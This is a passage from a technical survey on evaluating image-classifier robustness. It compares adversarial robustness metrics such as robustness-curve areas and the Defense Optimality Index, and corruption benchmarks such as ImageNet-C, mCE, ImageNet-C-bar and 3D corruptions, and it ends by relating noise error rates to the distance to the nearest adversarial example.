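as long as the area extends to the point where the curve reaches zero. Model A's area is 40/5 = 8 and model B's is 50/5 = 10, in steps of 1/255.

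The Defense Optimality Index in *Adversarial Frontiers* compares this area with that of an imaginary best model. For each image, the imaginary model has the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves. With only A and B in the pool, its distances are 1, 9, 10, 14 and 27, with an average of 12.2. The index is then

DOI(A) = 8 / 12.2 = 65.6%

DOI(B) = 10 / 12.2 = 82.0%

B ranks above A on the index, although A is twice as accurate at 8/255. All models share the same denominator and endpoint, so the index ranks them by average smallest distance, one of the oldest measures in the field. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* had already recommended the mean or median distance as the most useful single number for attacks without a budget. The mean and median can rank models differently. B has the larger mean here, but its median distance is 5 and A's is 10.

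Cinà and colleagues warn that raw areas under the robustness curves of different models are not directly comparable, because the models' clean accuracies differ. They wanted to compare attacks, and images that the model already gets wrong should not count towards an attack's success. When ranking models, however, errors on clean images also matter, so it is reasonable to let them reduce the area.

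The published index values show how much testing at a single budget can miss. At the usual l_2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, an l_1-trained model by Jiang and colleagues has 62.2% robust accuracy and ranks 14th of 20, just behind an l_inf-trained model by Gowal and colleagues with 62.7%. On the index, Jiang's model ranks third with 73.9%, while Gowal's ranks 16th with 54.2%. The average perturbation needed to fool Jiang's model is therefore more than a third larger. The two models' curves nearly meet at a budget of 0.5, so nearly all of this difference must come from larger budgets.

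Under l_inf on ImageNet, a model by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ranks first at 4/255, by one image in 1,000, but fourth on the index.

Under l_inf on CIFAR-10, the most studied setting, ranking models at 8/255 or by the index makes little difference. The index can separate three models that all score 0.0% at 8/255, but none of the other 17 moves by more than two places between the two rankings.

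### The case for a single budget

A fixed budget keeps results comparable over the years and can also match the purpose of a defence. Croce and colleagues say one advantage of RobustBench is that it uses the threat models that the submitted models were trained with. They say the known faults of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, include excessively large perturbations and tests in threat models that the defences were not trained for.

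Testing at a single perturbation budget also often takes less computation. A fixed-budget attack can stop as soon as it finds an error, whereas a minimum-norm attack has to keep searching in case a smaller perturbation exists. On the 13 test models in *Adversarial Frontiers*, AutoAttack's average number of queries per image under l_inf ranged from 192 for a model with no robustness to 6,691 for one of the strongest. The full ensemble's query limit is 12,000 per image.

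The ensembles can save some of that computation by stopping early, because additional queries can only lower a curve. After 4,000 queries under l_inf, the curve for Maini and colleagues' model was already entirely below the curve for Gowal's model after 12,000, so a developer choosing between the two could reject Maini's at that point. If the curves are close, the same run can continue to 8,000 or 12,000 queries.

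Attacks can also exploit a known budget, as Auto-PGD does by setting its first step size in proportion to epsilon. This may explain why AutoAttack remained slightly stronger than the largest ensemble at the l_inf reference budgets of 8/255 and 4/255. Robust accuracy on the test models was on average 0.2 percentage points lower under AutoAttack.

For the other norms, the ensembles were stronger even at AutoAttack's reference budgets, by an average of 1.5 points under l_2 and 0.6 under l_1. The largest gap under l_2 was for Rodríguez-Muñoz's ImageNet model, whose accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. Knowing the budget in advance therefore gives a small advantage in only one norm, which is not a general reason to prefer fixed-budget attacks.

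### Does the index avoid choosing epsilon?

*Adversarial Frontiers* describes its index as a ranking that needs no reference epsilon. The user enters no budget, but the area under the curve still involves a choice about budgets. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) explains that the area is proportional to the accuracy a user should expect if every perturbation size up to the endpoint is equally likely. One point of accuracy between 20/255 and 21/255 therefore counts as much as one between 1/255 and 2/255. Few attackers or applications would produce perturbation sizes spread this evenly.

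The choice of endpoint can also change which model ranks higher. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, computed the area under the robustness curve on CIFAR-10 up to 16/255, beyond which they judged the perturbation visible, and up to 30/255, beyond which they thought people would no longer recognise the class. Model A beats model B by 8.0 to 7.8 when the area stops at 16/255, but B wins by 10 to 8 when it extends to 30/255.

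The Defense Optimality Index covers every budget up to the one where the hypothetical best model's accuracy reaches zero. That endpoint depends on the single most resistant image for any model in the pool. A model can therefore score higher for keeping the original label at budgets where that label may no longer be right.

McCoppin and colleagues' measure excludes the part of the curve below a minimum useful accuracy. If a user needs at least 50%, A scores 7.8 and B only 3.8. They also compared ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 for different l_2 budgets. With a minimum of 70%, a network trained at 0.5 scored higher than those trained at larger budgets, whose gains lay mostly below the threshold. McCoppin and colleagues say that an area without a threshold would favour the larger training budgets.

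A model's average distance also rises when it gains distance on images that are already safe. More than half of B's total distance comes from image 5. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar problem with certificates. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and certifies a larger l_2 radius when the answers are more consistent. With noise of standard deviation 1, raising the consistency from 99% to 99.9% adds as much radius as raising it from 0% to 76%. The training methods that had improved the average radius also made models worse on hard images.

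That extreme imbalance comes from the certificate's formula and does not apply to distances found by attacks, but one weakness carries over. A classifier that answers "frog" to everything is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 images, and no perturbation can change its answer. If each of those images gets the largest possible l_inf distance, 255/255, the average over the test set is 25.5/255, more than twice B's.

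Finally, the index values depend on which models are in the pool. Suppose a third model has a distance of 47 on image 1 and misclassifies the other four. Adding it raises the imaginary best model's average from 12.2 to 21.4, so A's index falls from 65.6% to 37.4% and B's from 82.0% to 46.7%. Their order stays the same because both are divided by the same average. *Adversarial Frontiers* deals with this by publishing a fixed pool for future comparisons.

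In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the rankings were identical at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. This is evidence that the attacks were strong enough, but it does not show whether all budgets should count equally. *Adversarial Frontiers* advises users to consider where along the curve robustness matters for them. With the distance for each image, they can compute the accuracy at any budget or the area over any range of budgets.

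## Common corruptions as a test condition

Benchmarks grade common corruptions, such as fog, blur and JPEG compression, by five numbered severity levels rather than by a norm budget. Whoever writes the software chooses how strong the corruption is at each level. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) set most of the levels the field uses by introducing ImageNet-C, a corrupted copy of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

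### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types in four groups. Each group also has one extra type, which developers may use to tune their models.

| Group | Test corruptions | Held out for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
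| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Each type of corruption imitates an image fault with an ordinary cause. Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and zoom blur appears when a camera moves quickly towards an object. Brightness counts as a weather corruption because it varies with daylight.

The software applies every type at five severities to every validation image, which gives 75 versions of each image and 3.75 million files in all. Where possible, the corruption varies from image to image. For example, each picture gets its own fog pattern. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression artefacts.

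CIFAR-10-C does the same for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. According to the data record by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*, each corruption file starts with the whole test set at severity 1 and ends with it at severity 5.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions and ask anyone who does to say so. Developers may train on any other data and distortions.

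A severity is a setting in the software. For Gaussian noise, it is the standard deviation of the random number that the program adds to each pixel value. YAMLE, a machine-learning library with an adapted copy of the original code, uses these values:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet size, scale 0 to 1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| in brightness steps of 1/255 | 20 | 31 | 46 | 66 | 97 |
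| CIFAR size, scale 0 to 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| in brightness steps of 1/255 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 23 | 26 |

Severity 5 noise at CIFAR size is weaker than severity 2 noise at ImageNet size, so noise severities are not comparable between the two datasets. A higher severity can also change the kind of distortion. Elastic distortion on ImageNet combines a skew of the whole picture with small local ripples. At severities 1 and 2, the skew moves its reference points by up to 10% and 20% of the image's side, respectively. From severity 3 on, that limit drops to 2%, and the ripples cause most of the distortion.

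### Mean corruption error and average accuracy

Let E(f, c, s) be the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s. The simplest score is the average accuracy over all types and severities:

average accuracy = 1 − (average of E(f, c, s) over all c and s)

Some corruptions are much harder than others, and Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The corruption error of model f on corruption c is

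CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. SqueezeNet, a small network, scored 104.4%.

The mCE measures a model's errors relative to AlexNet's, so it differs from the model's actual error rate. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training has an mCE of 76.7%. Multiplying each of its 15 corruption errors by AlexNet's error rate on that corruption and averaging the results gives an actual error rate of about 61%, or about 39% accuracy.

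The two measures can rank models differently. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet's error rate is 88.6% on Gaussian noise and 56.5% on brightness. Suppose that a benchmark consists of only these two corruptions and that two models have the following error rates:

| | Noise error | Brightness error | Average accuracy | CE, noise | CE, brightness | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% | 50% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 69.3% |
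| Model B | 72% | 30% | 49% | 81.3% | 53.1% | 67.2% |

Model B has the better mean corruption error (mCE) even though model A has the higher average accuracy. mCE divides a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's, and AlexNet made fewer errors on brightness than on noise, so one percentage point on brightness counts 1.57 times as much as one on noise.

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline can be used, even one that is always wrong. With that baseline, the mCE is the average error, and model A would rank first. The baseline therefore determines how much each corruption counts, and there is no reason to expect the weighting AlexNet produces to be right for a camera in use today.

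Models also score better on both measures if they are more accurate on clean images. To remove this effect, Hendrycks and Dietterich define a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error from its corrupted errors before dividing. ResNet-50's error rises from 23.9% on clean images to about 61% on corrupted ones, and AlexNet's rises from 43.5% to about 79%. ResNet-50's increase is slightly larger, so its relative mCE is 105.0%, even though it makes far fewer errors overall. Some later designs improved both mCE and relative mCE. For example, a ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, scored 62.2% and 80.1% respectively.

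### A fixed list without a search

ImageNet-C tests every model on the same corrupted images, so a tester can compare two models image by image. Because it doesn't search for inputs that fool a particular model, as an attack does, the accuracy it measures is exact for its list of corruptions, not an upper bound on robust accuracy.

The corruptions have no common distance limit. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, the mildest Gaussian noise has an l_2 length of about 0.08 × √150,528, or 31, before clipping to the valid range, while the usual l_2 budgets for ImageNet are 2 and 3. At CIFAR size, the mildest noise has a length of about 2.2, more than four times the usual budget of 0.5. Brightness at severity 1 raises the largest colour value of each pixel by about 25 steps, unless it reaches the maximum first, compared with an l_inf budget of 4.

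Corruption types differ in difficulty at the same severity level. AlexNet's average error ranges from 56.5% on brightness to 92.3% on impulse noise. "Robust up to severity 3" therefore means different things for different corruption types, whereas "robust up to 8/255" has a single meaning within the l_inf norm.

Most of the corruptions are plainly visible, and the strongest can hide the object. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the range as "negligible to pulverizing". *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representations, leaves out severity 5 because it often obscures the object. If nobody can tell what a picture shows, an error on it reveals little about the model, so 100% accuracy is probably not a realistic target for the full list of corruptions.

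### What an ImageNet-C score can refer to

Testers still have several choices to make, even though stored files should make scores easy to reproduce. On their software page, Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer their stored JPEGs to corruptions computed in memory. The stored files are the same for everyone, while the software draws new random noise on each run and skips the final JPEG compression.

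Preprocessing can also affect model rankings. RobustBench used to enlarge ImageNet-C images to 256 by 256 pixels and then crop them to the central 224 by 224, a common routine for ordinary ImageNet photographs. ImageNet-C images are already 224 by 224, so this step needlessly removed about 23% of each image's area and resampled the rest. Croce and colleagues corrected it in May 2022, which swapped the top two models on the leaderboard.

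Training code can change mCE by more than many published improvements do. The usual ResNet-50 baseline has an mCE of 76.7%, but the supplement to *The Many Faces* (2021) reports 80.6% for a ResNet-50 trained with a different codebase. A new method that reaches 75% would lower mCE by 1.7 or 5.6 points, depending on which baseline it started from.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's page has a leaderboard for ResNet-50 networks trained on the standard ImageNet data. The best entry has an mCE of 53.6% and combines two ways of altering training images, DeepAugment and AugMix. The project's last update was in August 2022, so this is a historical record and not the current limit. Extending it is difficult because recent papers use the same files in different ways:

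- *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses severity 5 only, which leaves 750,000 of the 3.75 million images.
- *SwordBench* uses severities 1 to 4 and counts 19 corruptions, which is the number of test types and held-out types together.
- *BIRD* (2025), on transferring robustness from one network to another, also counts 19 and illustrates the severity scale with speckle noise, one of the four types meant for tuning.
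- *A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses severity 3 only.

The first of these papers also belongs to the field of test-time adaptation, in which a model updates itself on unlabelled test images as they arrive, so it can adjust to the fog or noise it is being tested on. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, lists ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C as still among the field's widely used benchmarks. A score from such a model is not comparable with one from a model whose weights stay fixed.

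### Corruptions that overlap

An average over 15 corruptions weights each equally, but several test nearly the same ability. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measured this overlap in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* by checking whether training on one corruption makes a model more robust to another.

For two corruptions c1 and c2, they train three copies of a network: m1 with c1 added to half of its training images, m2 with c2 added to half, and a standard copy s with neither. Let R(m, c) be a model's accuracy on images with corruption c divided by its accuracy on clean images. The overlap score is the average of two ratios, or zero if that average is negative:

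[R(m1, c2) − R(s, c2)] / [R(m2, c2) − R(s, c2)]

[R(m2, c1) − R(s, c1)] / [R(m1, c1) − R(s, c1)]

Each ratio compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the tested one. Suppose the standard network keeps 40% of its accuracy under either of two kinds of noise, and training on either kind raises this to 90% for that kind and 80% for the other. Both ratios are then 0.4/0.5, and the overlap is 0.8.

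Laugros and colleagues computed overlap scores for all pairs of corruptions in ImageNet-C, using two network designs and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Both designs gave very similar results. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture, overlapped significantly. The three noises, four blurs and pixelation, which make up more than half of the benchmark, contributed most to the total overlap.

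The researchers then took four ResNet-50 networks that other groups had trained for robustness and computed their mean corruption errors separately for these eight types and the other seven. They also tested two new corruptions that did not overlap with any in ImageNet-C. One paints a uniform border around the image, and the other covers a random square.

| Training method | Eight overlapping types | Other seven | Border | Square |
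|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods improved the network more on the overlapping types than on the other seven, and three of the four made it worse on the new corruptions. ANT, which trains on noise that a second network learns to make as harmful as possible, does better than AugMix on the full list of 15 types but worse on the other seven and on both new corruptions.

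Laugros and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to the benchmark's imbalance, since researchers had used ImageNet-C to judge their methods. This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, because ANT targets noise by design and the standard network had more room to improve on the eight overlapping types.

One proposal is to add a corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none of those already there. This would produce a balanced list, but balance is not always the goal. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur about as often as they do in the real world. By that definition, a list with many noise corruptions may be more accurate for a camera used mostly at night.

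### Training images that resemble the test

Developers usually remove the 15 test corruptions from their training augmentations, the random changes they make to training images, but this precaution may be too weak. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on overlaid copies of each image and tested them on motion blur, which none had seen in training. Several shifted copies overlaid look much like a blur. Networks trained on shifted or otherwise geometrically altered copies did much better than the baseline, while changing the colour of the copies brought no gain.

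To measure such resemblance, the researchers represented each image by its activations in the last hidden layer of a trained network, and each transformation by the average change it causes in those activations. The distance from an augmentation scheme to a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average to the nearest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. They used the nearest sample because a few similar training images are enough to keep error on a corruption low. In one test, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

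Mintun and colleagues trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic image operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, networks generally made fewer errors when their training images came closer to the test corruption, with a rank correlation above 0.6 between distance and error. Brightness was a clear exception.

They then built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, from corruptions that are unlike those in ImageNet-C. From 30 candidates, they chose the 10 most distant types and set the severities so that a network with ordinary training would find both benchmarks about equally hard. The error rates of ResNet-50 networks were:

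| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | −0.4 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | +0.7 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | +3.4 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | +7.3 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | +5.1 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | +4.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | +7.3 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, scores almost the same as AugMix on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, its advantage over ordinary training shrinks from 8.8 points to 1.1, while AugMix's shrinks from 8.9 to 5.3. DeepAugment with AugMix loses as much as Patch Gaussian but is still the best of the eight. Some of the progress on ImageNet-C carries over to unfamiliar corruptions, but the ImageNet-C score alone doesn't indicate how much.

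Five other networks, whose robustness came mainly from their architecture or from extra data, did not perform consistently worse on the new list. This supports the explanation that resemblance between training and test images inflates the scores. Stylized ImageNet fits this explanation less well because its error also rose, even though its repainted training images look unlike any of the corruptions.

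The four held-out corruptions, which include speckle noise and Gaussian blur, don't solve this problem. Mintun and colleagues point out that these resemble the test corruptions, so a method tuned on them may also fail on anything different. They recommend validating and testing on dissimilar corruptions, just as developers keep training and test images separate.

### Corruptions with depth, and newer lists

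Most ImageNet-C corruptions treat a photograph as a flat sheet. Motion blur smears a distant hill as much as a nearby fence, and fog is no thicker at the horizon. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use the distance from the camera to each point of the scene to correct this. In their fog model, the share of light that reaches the camera from a point at distance d is

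t = exp(−β · d)

where β sets the thickness of the fog. If half the light gets through from 10 metres away, a quarter gets through from 20 metres. The fog's own light replaces the missing part.

The full set has 20 corruptions, including camera shake, shallow focus, a flash, video compression and objects that block the view. Kar and colleagues also tried to make severity levels comparable with those in Hendrycks and Dietterich's list. Where a corruption has a counterpart there, they adjusted each severity level to match the counterpart's average structural similarity (a standard measure of how alike two images look) between clean and corrupted images.

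Ordinary photographs come without depth measurements, but a second network can estimate depth from the image. RobustBench uses this approach for ImageNet-3DCC, which applies 12 of the 3D corruptions at five severities. Croce and colleagues added it partly to check whether models had overfitted to ImageNet-C, although the leaderboard still ranks models by ImageNet-C. Kar and colleagues report that methods meant to improve robustness perform much worse under the 3D corruptions. Their main experiments tested models that estimate depth and surface direction, so this result is only indirect evidence about classifiers.

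Newer studies tend to combine these lists. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) tests classifiers on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC, and adds ImageNetV2-C, which applies the original 15 corruptions to a newer set of photographs. A method that has adapted to one list or one set of photographs is less likely to do well on all four. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) criticises the usual grouping of corruptions as a product of benchmark design. It instead classifies them by physical cause, visible effect and measurable severity, and aims to make existing benchmarks easier to interpret rather than to replace them.

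### From synthetic corruptions to new photographs

Testing a model on synthetic corruptions takes little effort because the images are already labeled. Many researchers hope that the results also predict how the model will perform on photographs from a new source. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, using 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. One new source was ImageNetV2, which other researchers had built by repeating the original ImageNet collection process. Models are less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original set, although people do about equally well on both.

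Accuracy on the original test set predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, so a better model will usually do better on both. Taori and colleagues therefore measured what they call effective robustness:

ρ(f) = accuracy on the new images − β(accuracy on the original images)

Here β is the accuracy a model would have on the new images if it followed the trend among ordinary models. If ordinary models with 80% accuracy on the original test set typically reach 70% on the new one, a model that scores 80% and 73% has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

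Across the models that had special training or extra data, effective robustness to synthetic corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation. For norm-bounded attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Individual corruptions such as brightness and Gaussian blur were better predictors than the average over all corruptions, but training on them did not make models substantially more robust to the ImageNetV2 photographs.

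The link was stronger on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. DeepAugment with AugMix, the best ResNet-50 entry on Hendrycks and Dietterich's leaderboard, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on this dataset.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asked whether a better choice of corruptions would better predict robustness to natural distribution shifts. They used the overlap scores to sort 40 corruptions into six categories, such as blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions, and generated 1,000 random benchmarks for each of several designs. Across 21 models, they correlated the average loss of accuracy on each benchmark with the loss on five natural datasets: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, sketches, objects in unusual positions, and photographs chosen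 because ResNet-50 networks misclassified them.

| Benchmark | Number of corruptions | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 categories, 3 types from each | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 categories, 2 types from each | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 categories, 1 type from each | 6 | 0.716 |
| 6 categories, 2 types from each | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 categories, 3 types from each | 18 | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 0.702 |

Six corruptions from six categories predicted slightly better than the 15 in ImageNet-C. Balance also helped, as the mean correlation for the 12-corruption benchmarks fell from 0.740 to 0.680 when the researchers made them increasingly unbalanced. However, the advantage over ImageNet-C is small, and with only 21 models, a single correlation near 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.1. ImageNet-C also predicted ImageNetV2 better, with a correlation of 0.857 compared with 0.785 for the 18-corruption benchmarks.

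Much of the gap between that 0.857 and the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for the same photographs probably comes from how the two papers measured robustness. Laugros and colleagues used the raw loss of accuracy and stated that their models had comparable clean accuracy. But the models ranged from ResNet-18 to ResNeXt-101, two designs about nine points apart on clean images in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests. If stronger networks generally lose less on both kinds of image, the two losses will correlate even when corruption robustness adds nothing to what clean accuracy already predicts. Taori and colleagues remove the effect of clean accuracy, so their result is more relevant to a developer who already knows a model's clean accuracy and wonders whether a corruption test will add anything.

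Mintun and colleagues suggest that a corruption score carries over to real images when the synthetic corruption looks like the change in those images. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs of the same kinds of object as ImageNet, with no particular lens or sensor fault, so there is little reason to expect a noise test to predict accuracy on them. Synthetic blur has a closer real counterpart, and Laugros and colleagues cite earlier evidence that robustness to it strongly predicts robustness to real blur. A developer worried about shaky cameras can therefore trust the blur scores more than the average over all 15 corruption types.

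## Worst-case and average-case robustness compared

Attack benchmarks score a model by its worst result on each image, and corruption benchmarks score it by its average result over many altered images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define both in terms of the error set E, which contains every input that the model misclassifies:

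worst-case robustness = the share of clean images with no member of E within distance ε

average-case robustness = the share of corrupted images that lie outside E

The corrupted images come from a chosen distribution, such as test photographs with Gaussian noise.

### Equal percentages with different meanings

Suppose a tester makes 100 noisy copies of each of 100 images. Model A gets every copy of 90 images right and every copy of the other 10 wrong. Model B gets 90 of the 100 copies of each image right. Both have an average accuracy of 90%. If an image counts only when the model gets all its copies right, A still scores 90% but B scores 0%.

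If both measures use the same set of perturbations, average accuracy can't be lower than robust accuracy, because an image classified correctly under every perturbation is also classified correctly under random ones from that set. Benchmarks use different sets for the two measures, so the order can reverse. For example, Ford and colleagues measured 44.2% accuracy on the heaviest fog for the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had published, slightly below the 45.8% Mądry and colleagues reported under a 20-step attack at 8/255.

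An average score also holds only for the distribution on which it was measured. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise and tested it on noise of severity 5. It scored 57% when they added the noise in memory, but 10% on the stored ImageNet-C files, which differ only by slight JPEG compression.

The choice between worst case and average case is separate from the choice of perturbation type. For example, a tester can search for the most harmful snow. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Snow to Rain*, using a learned model that adds snow or rain to pictures of traffic signs. Training on the most harmful weather they could find gave the most robust classifiers. Training on random weather took less computation and gave slightly lower accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

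Conversely, a tester can draw random perturbations from a norm ball. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, did so for 229 models. Their noise score covers only images that a network classifies correctly before any noise, whereas their score under attack covers all test images. Multiplying the noise score by clean accuracy gives a figure for all images, with every image that the network misclassifies unaltered counted as a failure. These are the results for three CIFAR-10 networks under uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per value:

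| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Noise 0.03, published | Noise 0.03, all images | Noise 0.12, published | Noise 0.12, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 47.1% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 70.5% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 83.5% | 94.9% | 79.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to random noise "for free". The adversarially trained network leads at both noise levels in their published scores, but those scores leave out its loss of clean accuracy. It misclassifies 16% of images without any noise, so over all images it trails the ordinary network by 9 points at noise level 0.03. At 0.12, it leads the ordinary network by 35 points but only ties with a network trained on Gaussian noise, which reaches 79.6% on the same measure.

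Which measure matters depends on whether someone chooses the perturbation. The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction for high-risk systems. Paragraph 4 of Article 15 requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and paragraph 5 covers attacks. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists adversarial examples among the attacks that cybersecurity measures should prevent.

### Long noise and short attacks

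Severity 3 Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of 0.18. On a 224 by 224 image, its l_2 norm before clipping is about 70, or 23 times an attack budget of 3. The norm varies little between noise samples, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) notes that Gaussian noise in so many dimensions is close to a uniform draw from the surface of a sphere.

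Noise this long can do less harm than a short attack because its direction is random. Along any direction fixed in advance, such as the one in which the score of the correct label falls fastest, the noise moves the image by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.18. Nearly all of its length lies in the other 150,527 directions. An attacker with a budget of 3 can move the image by 3 in the harmful direction, about 17 times the noise's standard deviation.

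### From an error rate in noise to a distance

Ford and colleagues use this geometry to estimate how close the nearest error is. They start with a linear model, which has a flat decision boundary, so the error set is the half-space on the far side of that boundary.

1. Let d be the l_2 distance from the clean image to the boundary, and σ the standard deviation of the noise.
2. A noisy copy is an error only if the noise moves it more than d towards the boundary.
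3. The movement in that direction follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The error rate is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.
4. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

For an error rate of 10% under noise with standard deviation 0.08, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so the distance d to the boundary is about 0.10. At 224 by 224 pixels, the noise has a length of about 31, so the nearest error is about 300 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is. This ratio grows with image size because the length of the noise increases with the number of pixels, while d doesn't depend on it.

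The formula also shows that a good noise score is weak evidence of robustness to attacks. If a model classifies 1,000 noisy copies of an image correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. With noise of 0.08, a flat boundary could then be only 0.22 from the image. A boundary at a distance of 3 would require an error rate of about 10^-307, which is too small to confirm by sampling.

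Neural networks don't have flat decision boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with its nearest errors farther away than predicted.

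In one of their examples, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" under noise of 0.08. That error rate puts the boundary with "miniature poodle" at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.189. An attack that could choose any wrong label found "indri" at only 0.024, so the error rate for one label does not show how close the others are.

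### Where the half-space assumption fails

The prediction for a clean image assumes that the nearby error set is roughly a half-space. If it isn't, the predicted distance to the nearest error can be too short or too long. It is too short if a classifier is right on everything within 31.1 of the clean image and wrong on everything beyond. Noise of 0.08 has a length of almost exactly 31, so about 10% of noisy copies fall outside that radius. The formula then predicts an error at a distance of 0.10, but no attack shorter than 31.1 works. The predicted distance is too long if the error set has a thin spike that almost touches the clean image. Random noise practically never hits the spike, so the classifier looks perfect in the noise test, but an attack can find the spike.

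Mądry and colleagues' handwritten-digit network is an exception. Adversarial training made it resist small l_inf attacks, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise of 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network thresholding pixel values, which violates the assumption.

For noisy images, a version of the argument holds without any assumption about the boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a model's error rate μ under noise with standard deviation σ is below 50%, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With a 10% error rate and σ = 0.08, at least half of the noisy copies therefore need a further perturbation of at most 0.10 to cause an error. For a given error rate, the noisy copies are farthest from an error when the errors form a half-space. The five networks that Ford and colleagues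 tested were already close to this limit.

The same formula gives a guarantee for randomised smoothing, which labels an image by a vote over noisy copies. In a two-class problem, if 90% of copies get the right label under noise of 0.08, no l_2 perturbation shorter than 0.10 can change the result. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) outlines the proof, which uses the arrangement of votes that is easiest to overturn, again a half-space. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network's answer on a single image.

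### Adversarial training tested on corruptions

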